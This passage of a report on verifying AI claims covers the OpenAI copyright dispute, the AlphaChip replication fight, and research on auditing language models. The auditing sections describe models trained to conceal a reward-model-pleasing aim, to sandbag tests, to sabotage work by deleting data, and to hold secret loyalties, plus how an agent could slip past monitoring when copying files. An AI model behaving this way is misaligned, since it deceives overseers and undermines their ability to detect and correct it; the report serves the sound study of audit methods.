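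The publishers want to stop OpenAI from using the 20 million logs. In their sanctions motion, they say that OpenAI kept deleting conversations and so had to replace more than a million of those the publishers had picked, and that it replaced another 731,402 because of a processing error. They say this left too few conversations in which ChatGPT had searched the web. To double the rate of copying found in the sample, the missing million would have needed about 20 times as much copying as the rest. That seems unlikely if the deletions were unrelated to copying, but users may well delete some kinds of chat more than others, and the sample can't represent the billions of conversations that OpenAI had deleted before the sample was drawn.

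The motion also accuses OpenAI of misleading the court. In May 2025 its engineer Vincent Monaco swore that the company had no mechanism for searching a large set of logs for specific content. The publishers say he admitted in April 2026 that it had such tools, and that an earlier admission would have made fourteen motions and eleven hearings unnecessary. They want Stein to treat substantial regurgitation as proven. OpenAI replied in August that the publishers were trying to "rewrite history" and make an "end run around proving their case", according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026).

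In their own request for judgment, the publishers put off their claims about ChatGPT's answers until the court rules on sanctions. They argue that copying whole articles for training was unlawful, however rarely ChatGPT repeats them. OpenAI cites the low rate of repetition as evidence that training was fair use. The combined suits were still pending in November 2026. Hendrix (2026) reported in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* that Stein had accepted 56 briefs from outside groups but had not yet decided whether the training was fair use.

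## Google's chip-design system: a replication disputed for using too little compute

Few academic groups could afford tests as large as those the news publishers ran on OpenAI's models. When researchers with less compute fail to reproduce a company's result, the company can reply that they did not run its system properly. Google has replied this way to challengers of AlphaChip, its system for laying out computer chips. The challengers later repeated their study with most of the resources Google said they had lacked.

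### Placing blocks on a chip

A chip design may contain a few hundred large components, called macros, and millions of small ones, called standard cells. Designers must fit the macros onto the chip without overlaps and leave room for the rest, so that the wires are short and not too crowded. They can measure a layout's speed and power use properly only after commercial software has placed every cell and routed every wire. Layout programs therefore optimise a quicker estimate. Google's is

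proxy cost = wirelength + γ × density + λ × congestion,

where γ and λ are weights. The wirelength of a group of connected points is the width plus the height of the smallest rectangle around them. Points at (0, 0), (3, 1) and (2, 4), for example, have a wirelength of 3 + 4 = 7. Density and congestion measure how full the most crowded parts of the chip are with components and wires.

AlphaChip uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward:

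1. The program divides the chip into a grid and groups the standard cells into clusters.
2. A neural network places the macros one at a time on the grid.
3. A simpler method places the clusters around them.
4. The program calculates the proxy cost, and the network adjusts itself to make cheaper layouts more likely.

The network can also practise on other designs first, which is called pre-training.

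In *Nature* in June 2021, Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues claimed that the method took under six hours to produce layouts as good as or better than those of human experts on all key measures. Their main results covered five blocks of Google's AI chip, the TPU. They also reported beating two existing methods, simulated annealing and RePlAce. Simulated annealing, a technique from the 1980s, makes random changes to a layout and sometimes accepts a worse one to avoid getting stuck. RePlAce, an academic program, spreads components out as if they were electric charges.

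### The San Diego replication

Google published code in January 2022, seven months after the paper, but withheld the TPU blocks, the 20 blocks used for pre-training, and the pre-trained model. It supplied two parts of the program only in compiled form, including the one that calculates the proxy cost.

A team at the University of California, San Diego, reconstructed these two parts and wrote its own version of simulated annealing, because Google had not released the one it used. *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023) also lists differences between Google's paper and its code. Both weights were 0.01 in the paper but 1.0 and 0.5 in the code, and Google's engineers recommended 0.5 for both. The code also needed a rough initial placement from commercial design software, which Google's paper did not mention.

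The team tested three public processor designs, each in a 45-nanometre and a 12-nanometre version. Simulated annealing achieved a lower proxy cost than Google's method in four of the six cases and shorter wires in five, although Google's method did better on total timing violations in four. Human designers beat Google's method on the two larger processors. On the 45-nanometre BlackParrot, the human layout used 30% less wire than Google's, and the layout from a commercial Cadence program used 37% less. Google's method beat the human designers on the small Ariane processor and narrowly beat RePlAce overall, so the study confirmed part of the original claim.

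In *The False Dawn*, Markov (2023) combined these results with an unpublished study, *Stronger Baselines*, and argued that Google had not improved on existing methods. He complained that the *Nature* paper left pre-training out of its six-hour figure and did not describe the human designers Google's system had beaten. He also thought Google had handicapped RePlAce by giving it clusters of cells, when it was designed to place each cell separately.

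Markov worked for Synopsys, which sells chip-design software, and had co-written *Stronger Baselines*. An April 2024 version of his critique disclosed both facts. Google's researchers complain that he left them out when he republished it that November.

*Stronger Baselines* was written partly by Google staff who could use the TPU blocks and the internal code. According to Markov, the paper gave both methods as much compute as the *Nature* paper had used, and simulated annealing still did better. Google refused to let it be published. An internal committee found that the experiments did not support the paper's conclusions, and the AlphaChip researchers say they showed the committee settings with which their method did better. Equal compute did not settle the argument, because the two groups still disagreed about how to configure the program.

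### Google's answer

Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* that the San Diego team had never run the published method. They said the team had skipped pre-training, used far less compute, stopped training early and tested designs for outdated manufacturing processes. The table compares the resources used in the original work, the first San Diego study and a second one, which a journal accepted in December 2025.

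| Resource | Google, 2021 | San Diego, 2023 | San Diego, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 48 hours on 20 TPU blocks | None | Google's released model, and the team's own pre-training |
| Experience collectors | 512 | 26 | 256 |
| GPUs | 16 | 8 | 8 |
| Training on each design | Under 6 hours | 32 to 81 hours at 45 nm (200 iterations) | 400 iterations |
| Manufacturing process | Below 7 nm | 45 and 12 nm | 7 nm designs added |

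Experience collectors are programs that try out layouts and send the results to the GPUs, the processors that train the network.

### Which resources mattered

A developer has good reason to reject a replication for lacking a resource, such as compute, if that resource would probably have changed the result and the challenger could have obtained it. The objection is stronger if the developer had told outsiders that they needed the resource.

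The objection about GPUs is weak. Goldie and colleagues support it with a chart from a 2022 Google paper, in which more GPUs produced better layouts. But the chart covers at most eight GPUs, the number the San Diego team used, and the same paper recommended an eight-GPU set-up.

The shortage of collectors was more serious, since the team had only about a twentieth as many as Google. The team's training ran at 0.9 steps a second, compared with 2.3 in a run that Google published. Google's run took 14 hours, so the team allowed 36 hours to complete about the same number of steps. This is a fair correction if extra collectors only speed up training, but it may not be enough if they also improve the final layout. A Google engineer told the team in August 2022 that its result "could potentially improve further" with more resources.

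The team could probably have bought this compute. At illustrative prices of $3 an hour for a GPU and $5 an hour for a 96-thread server, 16 GPUs and ten servers would cost about $5,300 for 54 hours, which is long enough for pre-training and one six-hour run. Ten servers could run 512 collectors if the team put as many on each server as it did in 2025.

The lack of pre-training was a stronger objection, but money could not have solved that problem. On Ariane, Google's network took 48 hours without pre-training to approach the results it reached in six hours with it. But in 2023 outsiders had neither the pre-trained model nor the TPU blocks needed to recreate it. Google had also written in its code repository that training from scratch gave results "comparable or better" than those in the paper, which weakens its case for dismissing a study that trained from scratch. Jeff Dean, a co-author of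 the reply, had told a conference in December 2022 that the San Diego group had "reproduced the results".

Google's researchers answer that the code always allowed pre-training, since this means running it on several designs. The San Diego team could have pre-trained on public designs, but this might not have helped as much. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* describes how the system practises on blocks from earlier TPUs before laying out new ones. If the benefit depends on having similar older designs, outsiders cannot expect to get it from public ones.

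The challengers controlled how long training ran. Their charts, which covered four of the six cases, showed that two runs were still improving when training ended and two had become unstable. The challengers replied that Google's instructions did not call for training until improvement stopped. They later trained for longer, which improved some measures and worsened others but did not change the overall comparison.

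Goldie and colleagues say the challengers also withheld evidence. They say they asked more than ten times for the processed design files behind the 45-nanometre results and never received them. The challengers said their test designs were available to download, but nobody could repeat the comparison exactly without the processed files.

### *Nature*'s review and the second replication

*Nature* put a warning on the paper in September 2023 while it investigated. The next day it retracted an accompanying commentary that praised the work, according to Retraction Watch's *Nature flags doubts over Google AI study, pulls commentary* (2023). Andrew Kahng, the senior member of the San Diego team, had written the commentary and reviewed the paper for the journal, but had since changed his mind.

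The investigation ended in Google's favour. Goldie and colleagues quote an editor who wrote in April 2024 that there was "little that actually needs correcting". In September 2024 *Nature* removed the warning and published an addendum. According to *AlphaChip (controversy)*, a copy of a Wikipedia article, the addendum disclosed that the study had used coordinates from commercial design software.

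Google was probably right that these coordinates mattered little. The first San Diego study found that they shortened wires by up to 10%, but the team had removed them by placing every component at a single point, which Google's researchers said spoiled the clustering. When those researchers left the coordinates out and adjusted the clustering to compensate, wirelength on one TPU block hardly changed. The second San Diego study also did not reproduce the first study's finding.

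Google released a pre-trained model in August 2024, more than three years after the paper. Markov told Communications of the ACM that some of the original deficiencies remained even with Google's additions. The San Diego team used the model in its second study, *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, with almost ten times as many collectors and twice as many training iterations as in its first.

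Pre-training did help with one large design, an enlarged Ariane with 532 macros. Training from scratch failed on it, but training that started from Google's model succeeded. Simulated annealing still produced a better layout in a fraction of the time. Across the study, Cheng and colleagues found that simulated annealing and human designers outperformed AlphaChip by statistically significant margins. Google was right that the method needed pre-training, but adding it did not reverse the result.

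The team says its second study fully addresses Google's criticisms. This is slightly too strong, because the study still used half as many collectors and GPUs as Google did in 2021. The team says it stopped at 256 collectors because more would have added little speed. The study also strengthened simulated annealing with a technique from 1994, which makes it a good test of whether AlphaChip beats the best older methods. It is less direct evidence about whether AlphaChip beat the version of simulated annealing that Google used in 2021.

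### How Google could have settled the matter

Google could have run its full system on the San Diego designs and published the layouts. A layout is essentially a list of coordinates, so anyone with the commercial software can score it without training a network. This would have removed the argument about compute without revealing any TPU designs. Google's engineers had already run their code on one of the team's Ariane designs to check its set-up, so the extra work would have been modest. If Google had also released the pre-trained model in 2022, the team could have answered the main objection in its first study.

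Google offered evidence that outsiders could not check. In a blind internal test on 20 TPU blocks in May 2020, its AlphaChip method beat one commercial program by 13 to 4 with three ties, and another by 15 to 1 with four ties. Goldie and colleagues say the vendors' licences prevent a public comparison. They also report that Google used 10, 15 and 25 AlphaChip layouts in three successive TPUs. Markov suggested that a company might use an inferior tool of its own on less critical blocks. Goldie and colleagues replied that Google would not risk a multi-billion-dollar project to support a research paper. Their reply is plausible, and production use is good evidence that the layouts work, but it does not show how they compare with what another program would have produced.

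A contest can deal with unequal compute by giving everyone the same machines. One such contest in 2023 judged macro-placement programs on 198 hidden designs. Google did not enter, and the top six teams used conventional optimisation. But the rules penalised programs that took more than ten minutes, so a method that needed hours of training would have been at a disadvantage.

### OpenAI's o3 and FrontierMath

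A similar dispute arose over a language model's score on FrontierMath, a set of difficult, mostly unpublished mathematics problems. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved over 25% of them in a high-compute setting. Epoch AI, the research institute that created the benchmark, tested the public version of o3 in April 2025 and got about 10%.

Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have given the model more compute or better supporting software, and did not accuse it of inventing its score. Epoch also noted that OpenAI had probably used an earlier set of 180 problems, whereas Epoch's test had 290. OpenAI staff said the company had optimised the released model for speed and everyday use. OpenAI's December results had also included a lower score close to Epoch's.

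These explanations largely resolved the dispute, although nobody measured how much of the gap came from compute. Epoch could not repeat the December test because OpenAI had not released that version of the model. Epoch's 10% figure was more useful to customers because it described the model they could buy.

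## Experiments that measure how much access helps an auditor

Google and OpenAI could both argue that challengers would have got different results with more resources. Researchers can measure how much extra access helps by running an auditing game. One group trains a model to have a hidden fault, and auditors who don't know what the fault is try to find it. Since the trainers know the fault, they can count how often auditors with each kind of access find it.

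### A model with a concealed aim

The best-known game comes from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025), a study led by Anthropic. The researchers trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit the errors of reward models, the programs that grade a language model's answers during training. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, and a later Anthropic paper on the same model describe how this worked:

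1. The model read invented documents about a fictitious Oxford study. According to these documents, all reward models share 52 odd preferences, such as liking recipes that contain chocolate and disliking advice to see a doctor.
2. Further training rewarded the model for acting on 47 of these preferences. The researchers held back the other five to test whether it had learned the general aim of pleasing reward models or only 47 separate habits.
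3. The researchers also trained the model to hide its aim. This fitted the invented study, which said that reward models give very low scores to answers that admit to flaws in training.

Four teams then had three days to investigate the model without knowing its aim. Three could use its weights and training data, and all three found the aim. The fourth had only black-box access and did not find it. The successful teams' methods included unusual prompts, searches of the training data and sparse autoencoders, which split a model's activations into thousands of features that an auditor can try to label.

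The game's result is weak statistical evidence that access made the difference. If one of the four teams was going to fail for an unrelated reason, such as less skill, there was a one in four chance that it would be the team without the weights and training data. Three successes out of three are also compatible with a true success rate as low as 37%, because 0.37³ is about 0.05. The fourth team lacked both the weights and the data, so the game can't show which mattered more. It does show that a team with both can find a concealed aim in a few days.

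Black-box access could in principle have been enough. Marks and colleagues had the model continue a text that described the assistant in the third person, and 11.4% of the samples revealed something about reward-model preferences, compared with 1.2% when they had it write the user's next message. At these rates, an auditor would need about 25 samples with the first method, or 250 with the second, for a 95% chance of seeing such a clue. An ordinary chat window allows neither method, and both failed almost completely on the replication that Sheshadri and colleagues built from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B.

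### Searching the training data

Human auditors can't repeat an auditing game, because they know the answer after the first attempt. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Bricken, Wang and colleagues, 2025) replaced them with an AI agent that could talk to the model, use interpretability tools and search the training data. The agent found the concealed aim in 13% of its runs. Combining the findings of many parallel runs raised this to 42%, partly because single agents tended to fixate on their first idea. The researchers had used this game to develop the agent, so its results may be worse elsewhere.

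The agent depended heavily on semantic search, which finds documents by their meaning and doesn't need an exact match of words. An auditor with this tool can work as follows:

1. The auditor asks the model for some everyday answers and notices an oddity, such as chocolate in an omelette.
2. The auditor searches the training data for "reward model" or for a description of the oddity.
3. The search returns documents about the Oxford study, and the auditor sees that the list of preferences includes chocolate.
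4. The auditor tests the model on other items from the list. If it acts on those too, the documents probably explain its behaviour.

More data can make an auditor's task harder. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues gave some agents only the data from the first training stage, which contained the Oxford documents. These agents often searched for "reward model" and found the documents almost immediately. Agents that also had data from the later stages did worse, because they assumed the fault came from those stages and mostly searched there. A developer that hands over all its training data without explaining how it used each part may therefore help an auditor less than one that hands over only the relevant part.

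### Reading the activations

The usefulness of the agents' white-box tools also depended on training data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues explain that agents in the 2025 study could succeed with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, but failed with one whose training data did not include the invented documents. An outside auditor who receives only the weights would have to train the autoencoder without those documents.

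Natural language autoencoders are an attempt to avoid this problem. They use two modified copies of the model under investigation. One copy turns an activation into a short text, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from the text alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstructions, so the text has to carry information about the activation. An auditor uses the finished tool like this:

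1. The auditor asks for a recipe, and the model adds chocolate.
2. The auditor picks several points in the conversation and runs the tool on the model's activation at each one.
3. The tool returns a few short descriptions for each point. Many concern the topic or style of the text, but in successful runs some call the behaviour an example of "known reward model biases" or something similar. These appear most often at the point where the model's answer begins.
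4. The tool sometimes invents details, so the auditor looks for themes that recur at neighbouring points and then checks them by other means.

Agents that had this tool but no training data found the aim in 12% to 15% of runs, according to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). Agents that had other interpretability tools but no training data found it in less than 3%. This is better evidence than the human game that access to the weights helps by itself, although most runs still failed.

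An outsider might do worse than the researchers, who read the activations just before the model's midpoint, where earlier work on the same model had found the relevant concept. When they trained the tool on activations from two-thirds of the way through the model, its descriptions never mentioned reward models. Computing cost is less of an obstacle for smaller models. Training the tool for a model with 27 billion parameters took 16 GPUs a day and a half, or about $1,700 at the illustrative $3 per GPU-hour used earlier.

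### AuditBench

The results so far all concern one hidden aim. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B with 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or secretly favouring a country. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, or 896 attempts per set. The agent could always chat with the model, and it succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right.

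| Tool added to ordinary chat | Access | Success |
|---|---|---|
| None | Black-box | 35.5% |
| Results from Petri, a program that runs long test conversations | Black-box | 30.9% |
| Unusual prompt formats, used by the agent itself | Black-box | 34.5–35.0% |
| Writing the first words of the model's answers, with a helper | Black-box | 51.6% |
| Having the model write the user's messages, with a helper | Black-box | 53.2% |
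| Having the model continue plain text, with a helper | Black-box | 58.0% |
| "Honesty steering", which alters activations to make the model more candid | White-box | 22.3% |

The helper is another AI model that writes many varied prompts, runs them and returns all the results. With its help, black-box tools did better than any white-box tool. The three best methods all require prompt formats that an ordinary chat service does not offer, so a chat window is not enough. A challenger whose contract promises "black-box access" should therefore check which formats it includes.

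White-box tools helped with some models. They raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% with chat alone to 46.9% when the researchers had planted the behaviour with descriptive documents and used the simpler of two methods to train the model not to admit it. On models trained with the more thorough method, the agent's success rate was between three and four percentage points lower with white-box tools than with chat alone.

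Agents often used their tools poorly. They never used plain text continuation in two-thirds of the runs that offered it without a helper. In a model that cheated on coding tests, sparse autoencoders picked up features about the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agents kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Honesty steering made models admit to faults they did not have, and agents then pursued these false leads. Sheshadri and colleagues expect the problem to shrink as agents improve. Haiku 4.5 was a small model even in 2025, so a current agent might get more out of the same access.

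The scoring also overstates the auditor's success. A challenger who gave a court or regulator ten suspicions, only one of them correct, would not have proved much.

### When questioning is enough

Auditors need less access if a model does not hide its fault. For *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work, for instance by deleting data, but not to conceal the sabotage. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations with these three models and two harmless ones. A human researcher then classified all five correctly within two hours, without examining the models' internals.

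The agent's own report identified only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had correctly flagged many conversations with the other two, but lost this evidence when it summarised and averaged thousands of results. The researcher found the evidence by reading the highest-scoring conversations. The researcher also did this job for Anthropic's real audits and knew what to look for, which an outsider might not.

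Questioning a model can fail completely when its fault is narrow and concealed. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) tested five black-box techniques on models trained to secretly serve one party's interests. None of them detected the loyalty, even when the auditors knew the conditions that activated it. Each technique had only 30 attempts per model, and zero successes in 30 is compatible with a true rate of nearly 10%. But every technique scored zero on every trained model, so the true rates were probably much lower. Detection rose modestly when the auditors knew whom the model served.

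### Permission to train the model

Some access to internals may not help either. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), led by the UK AI Security Institute, tested whether auditors could detect sandbagging, which means performing below one's real ability on a test. A team of three or four people received five models, two of which were sandbagging. The team had 160 person-hours and could read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes, simple programs that look for signs of deception in a model's activations.

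The team classified only one of the five models correctly. They missed one of the two sandbaggers and wrongly flagged all three harmless models. Calling every model a sandbagger would have got two right. The probes detected one sandbagger, but they also raised false alarms because the opposing team had given the models distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives.

The auditors then had another 80 person-hours and could now also train the models. Training on a single correct worked example restored the full performance of both sandbaggers. The score rose only to two out of five, because the same training sometimes improved the harmless models too, and the auditors could not always tell hidden ability from new learning.

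A challenger who disputes a claim that a model cannot do something dangerous does not need to know whether the model was hiding the ability, because success after a little training refutes the claim either way. For that challenger, permission to fine-tune the model would be more useful than permission to look at its activations. Real sandbagging may be harder to undo than the artificial kind, in which the models performed normally whenever a prompt contained a password. Taylor and colleagues also could not estimate how often each method works, because they had only one team and ten models, including those from a practice round.

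*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) looked for other kinds of fault by fine-tuning a small part of each model on a fixed set of prompts and answers. This exposed hidden behaviours without the auditor having to know what triggered them. The researchers have not yet compared this method with the others.

### Planted and natural faults

All these success rates come from faults that researchers planted, and the rates depended heavily on how they planted them. In AuditBench, agents succeeded 51.3% of the time across all tools on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest, although the groups had the same 14 behaviours and differed only in how the researchers had trained them. The gap between these groups is larger than the gap between ordinary chat and the best tool.

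Planting a fault can also damage a model in ways that ordinary training would not. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, examined a published model that its makers had trained to answer only "yes" or "no" according to a secret rule. When asked to explain a decision, it gave no reasons. An auditor who questions such a model will fail, but that failure is weak evidence about whether questioning would work on a normal chatbot. Other planted faults may be too easy to find, because training on a narrow topic can leave obvious traces in a model's activations.

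Wang and colleagues then trained 163 medical models to have a bias about patients' race, sex or age, and had an AI agent look for it. All three white-box tools helped the agent find the racial bias, but honesty steering made the age bias harder to find. Questioning worked best on models that often mentioned the bias in their written reasoning. There was no consistent link between how normal a model was and how much the tools revealed. The tools revealed more about the bias when racially biased models had better medical knowledge, but less when sex-biased models had better conversational ability. No fixed correction to the success rates from these games would therefore predict how audits of commercial models turn out.

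Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, and outsiders often lack the material to make one look real. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, gave an automated auditor the instructions, tool descriptions and code from real uses of a model. Its test conversations passed for real ones 32.8% of the time, compared with 4.6% without this material. The models' cheating rate did not change significantly, so in this case an auditor using the less realistic test would have found much the same result.

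These methods have been used on a fault that nobody planted. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. Descriptions from the natural language autoencoder suggested that, well before switching, the model had taken the user for a native speaker of that language. This led Anthropic's researchers to faulty training examples in which someone had translated the questions into English but not the answers. An outsider with the weights could have read the same descriptions, but would have needed the training data to find the cause.

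## Proposals for giving outsiders access

Researchers decide what each auditor receives in an auditing game, but in a real dispute the developer decides, usually in a contract that is not made public. Since 2024 several groups have proposed standard terms, which range from a better interface for a few weeks to permanent inspection teams. Other groups want to protect people who test a system without asking the developer first.

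### The argument against black-box audits

In their 2024 paper defining black-box and white-box access, Casper and colleagues also argued for giving auditors more access. At the time, as far as the public knew, outside auditors of leading private models had received only black-box access and a little documentation. Some companies defended this arrangement. While lobbying over the EU's AI Act in 2021, Google said there would "always be better methods" of verifying a system than direct access to its source code, and gave input/output auditing as an example.

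Casper and colleagues objected that a tester who sees only outputs can't examine the parts of a system separately. If a chatbot refuses to explain how to make a poison, the refusal may come from the model or from a separate filter, and the difference matters if someone steals the model and runs it without the filter. A developer that knows the test questions can also train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying fault. Asking the model to explain itself helps little, because its explanations often don't match how it reached the answer.

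With white-box access, an auditor can search for failures by following gradients, which show how small changes would affect the output. Researchers developed some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 this way. They used open models, whose weights anyone can download, and found that the attacks also worked on the closed ones.

The paper's example of what an auditor could learn from a model's internals is less convincing. The auditor wants to know whether a model panders to its users' political views. If a classifier that reads the model's activations can't distinguish conservative users from liberal ones, the model is unlikely to be treating them differently. But a capable model's activations will usually reflect what users say about their politics, so the classifier will usually succeed even if the model doesn't pander.

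The later auditing games only partly support the argument. Fine-tuning restored the full performance of both sandbagging models, but white-box tools sometimes made the AuditBench agents less successful.

Casper and colleagues also concluded that auditors should state what access they had. This disclosure reveals none of the developer's secrets. Without it, a reader can't tell whether auditors who reported no problem had spent a week chatting with the model or a month working with its weights.

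### Three levels of access

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) proposed three levels of access to fill the gap, each including everything in the one before.

| | Access Level 1 | Access Level 2 | Access Level 3 |
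|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Queries to several versions, including one without refusal training; the chain of thought; filters the evaluator can switch off | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data; token probabilities; control over how the model picks tokens | Activations and gradients; fine-tuning towards any objective; direct tests of the filters |
| Information | System prompt and tools; topics in the training data; statements about internal test results; design and performance of safeguards | Methods of the internal tests; settings used in deployment | Full internal test reports and transcripts; breakdown of the training data; filter thresholds |
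| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Suggested for | Minor updates and low-risk models | Large gains in ability | Step changes in ability, or releases that depend on the result |

The chain of thought is the reasoning text a model writes before it answers. The system prompt is the developer's standing instructions to the model.

Even Level 1, the lowest, offers more than evaluators have usually received. Outside evaluators had about a week with each of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no developer that had allowed more than 20 business days or had let outsiders use white-box methods on a closed model. They describe Level 1 as offering minimal time, but it has the same 20 days as Level 2, so the two levels differ only in access and information.

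Access to token probabilities is a modest addition that can make testing much less expensive for a challenger. A language model writes by giving every possible next token a probability and then drawing one. Suppose a model should answer "no" to a question but answers "yes" once in every 100,000 runs. With only black-box access, catching one "yes" takes the 300,000 runs and $6,000 calculated earlier. A challenger who can read the probabilities learns the rate from a single run.

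The shortcut works only if a single token determines the answer. If the model could word a harmful answer in thousands of ways, the challenger can't read its likelihood from one token's probability. If the model reasons before it answers, the probability also depends on the reasoning it wrote in that run, so the challenger has to average over many runs.

Developers object that such access could help someone steal the model, and token probabilities do reveal something about it. The last layer of a language model turns a list of d internal numbers into a score for each of tens of thousands of tokens, so every set of scores is a mixture of the same d patterns. Someone who collects more than d sets of scores and finds only d independent patterns among them has learned d, which the developer may regard as secret. In 2024, Carlini and colleagues did this to two older OpenAI models, for which d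 was 1,024 and 2,048, and recovered the whole last layer of each for under $20. They did not recover the other layers, so they were still far from stealing the model.

Charnock and colleagues think Level 2 is "clearly within reach" for the leading developers, because an interface can provide it while the weights stay on the developer's servers. They also warn that one kind of access can't simply replace another. Some faults are very hard to find without access to the model's internals, however much documentation the evaluator has. An evaluator who receives the internal test reports two days before the deadline will have very little time to read them.

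### The four AI Assurance Levels

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of a whole company. They grade how much confidence a reader can place in the result, whereas access levels describe what an evaluator receives.

| Level | Duration | Main access | Estimated cost | Feasible, as judged in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
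| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several model versions; limited internal documents | $300,000–$600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Partial access to internals; samples of logs; compute records; staff interviews | $1 million or more | By mid-2026, with investment |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; any system, process or decision | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
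| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs; hardware checks; inspections at short notice | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

Brundage and colleagues call the costs very uncertain. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all developers of the most capable models and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the few leading developers. They intend AAL-4 for situations such as verifying an agreement between the United States and China, where neither side would accept a company's claims without proof.

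The levels cover whole companies because an accurate audit of one product can miss the developer's greatest risks. A company may run dozens of models, some of them only for its own staff and with fewer restrictions than the public version. Findings also go out of date, because a new tool or a looser filter can change how a system behaves without any change to the model. An auditor therefore has to check that the version they tested is the one in use.

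Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw an adverse conclusion when a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors already do. Article 10 of the EU's Product Liability Directive applies the same idea in court. This approach is weaker in a voluntary audit because the company can decline to be audited.

### One claim at each level

Suppose a developer claims that its monitoring would catch an AI agent used by its staff if the agent tried to copy confidential files out of the company's network. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) divides the testing of such a claim into three parts: whether the monitor sees the activity, whether it recognises the activity as harmful, and whether it alerts a reviewer soon enough to prevent the harm.

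A failure in any part lets the agent through. If the monitor sees 95% of activity, recognises 90% of the copying attempts it sees, and a reviewer acts in time on 80% of those alerts, the company stops

0.95 × 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.684,

or about 68% of attempts. The company could truthfully advertise a 90% detection rate while nearly a third of attempts succeeded. The calculation assumes that attempts are spread evenly, and an agent that looked for unmonitored routes would succeed more often.

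At **AAL-1**, the auditor has a few weeks with the model and some company documents. They can check whether the model attempts the copying when told to and whether its chain of thought reveals the attempt. They probably cannot run the attempt through the company's own monitoring. At most, they could report that the documents describe a 90% detection rate and that they found nothing to contradict it.

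**AAL-2.** Over several months, the auditor repeats a sample of the company's tests, reads the records of past incidents and interviews the people who review alerts. They could also plant copying attempts. To tell a true miss rate of 20% from a claimed 10%, the auditor needs about 70 of these attempts. (This is the same test as in the earlier table of trials, with √(p(1 − p)) in place of √p because misses are no longer rare.) But the auditor has to assume that the sampled areas are typical. If one team's agents bypass the monitor and nobody mentions it, the auditor will probably not find out.

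At **AAL-3**, the auditor stays for years and may examine anything. They can compare the company's compute records with its monitoring logs. If agents used 1 million GPU-hours in a month and the logs account for only 930,000, the company must explain the other 7%. The auditor can also repeat the planted attempts whenever the company changes its models or monitors. They still have to trust that nobody has falsified the records.

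At **AAL-4**, the auditor assumes the company may be cheating. The auditor can detect any later change to the logs, the hardware certifies which software it ran, and several separate teams make unannounced visits. Rewards for whistleblowers make it risky for staff to hide a second, unmonitored system. Cheating should go undetected only if it uses a new method of evasion or an unknown flaw in the cryptography.

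Refuting the claim is much cheaper than confirming it. Even the 70 attempts needed to contest a 90% detection rate would cost only $350 at the earlier illustrative price of $5 a task. The challenger needs very little compute but does need permission to run the attempts on the live system, and no outside interface offers that permission.

The developer may object that such tests disrupt its work by setting off false alarms. Charnock and colleagues suggest labelling the evaluator's activity so that staff can filter out the alerts. The label would spoil any test of the staff who review alerts, so in those tests it should be visible only to someone who doesn't.

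A short audit can include deep access, although the four levels increase duration and depth together. In March 2026 one evaluator from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, worked inside Anthropic for three weeks and found previously unknown weaknesses in its live monitoring. The visit was as short as an AAL-1 audit, but the evaluator tested internal systems directly, which an AAL-1 auditor would not be able to do.

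### AEF-1 and the independence of evaluators

An evaluator negotiating alone with a large developer is in a weak position to demand any of this. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of independent evaluation organisations, therefore published a common standard, AEF-1, "Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations". Transluce promised the standard in *AI Evaluator Forum*, the invitation to the Forum's launch in San Diego. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) dates the first version to 4 December 2025.

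AEF-1 requires "sufficient technical access" to assess whatever characteristics the evaluation is about, according to the January paper by Charnock and colleagues. It also recommends giving evaluators, where relevant:

- the system prompt;
- information about the training process and data;
- the developer's own test results;
- known vulnerabilities;
- permission to fine-tune the model, if customers can do so.

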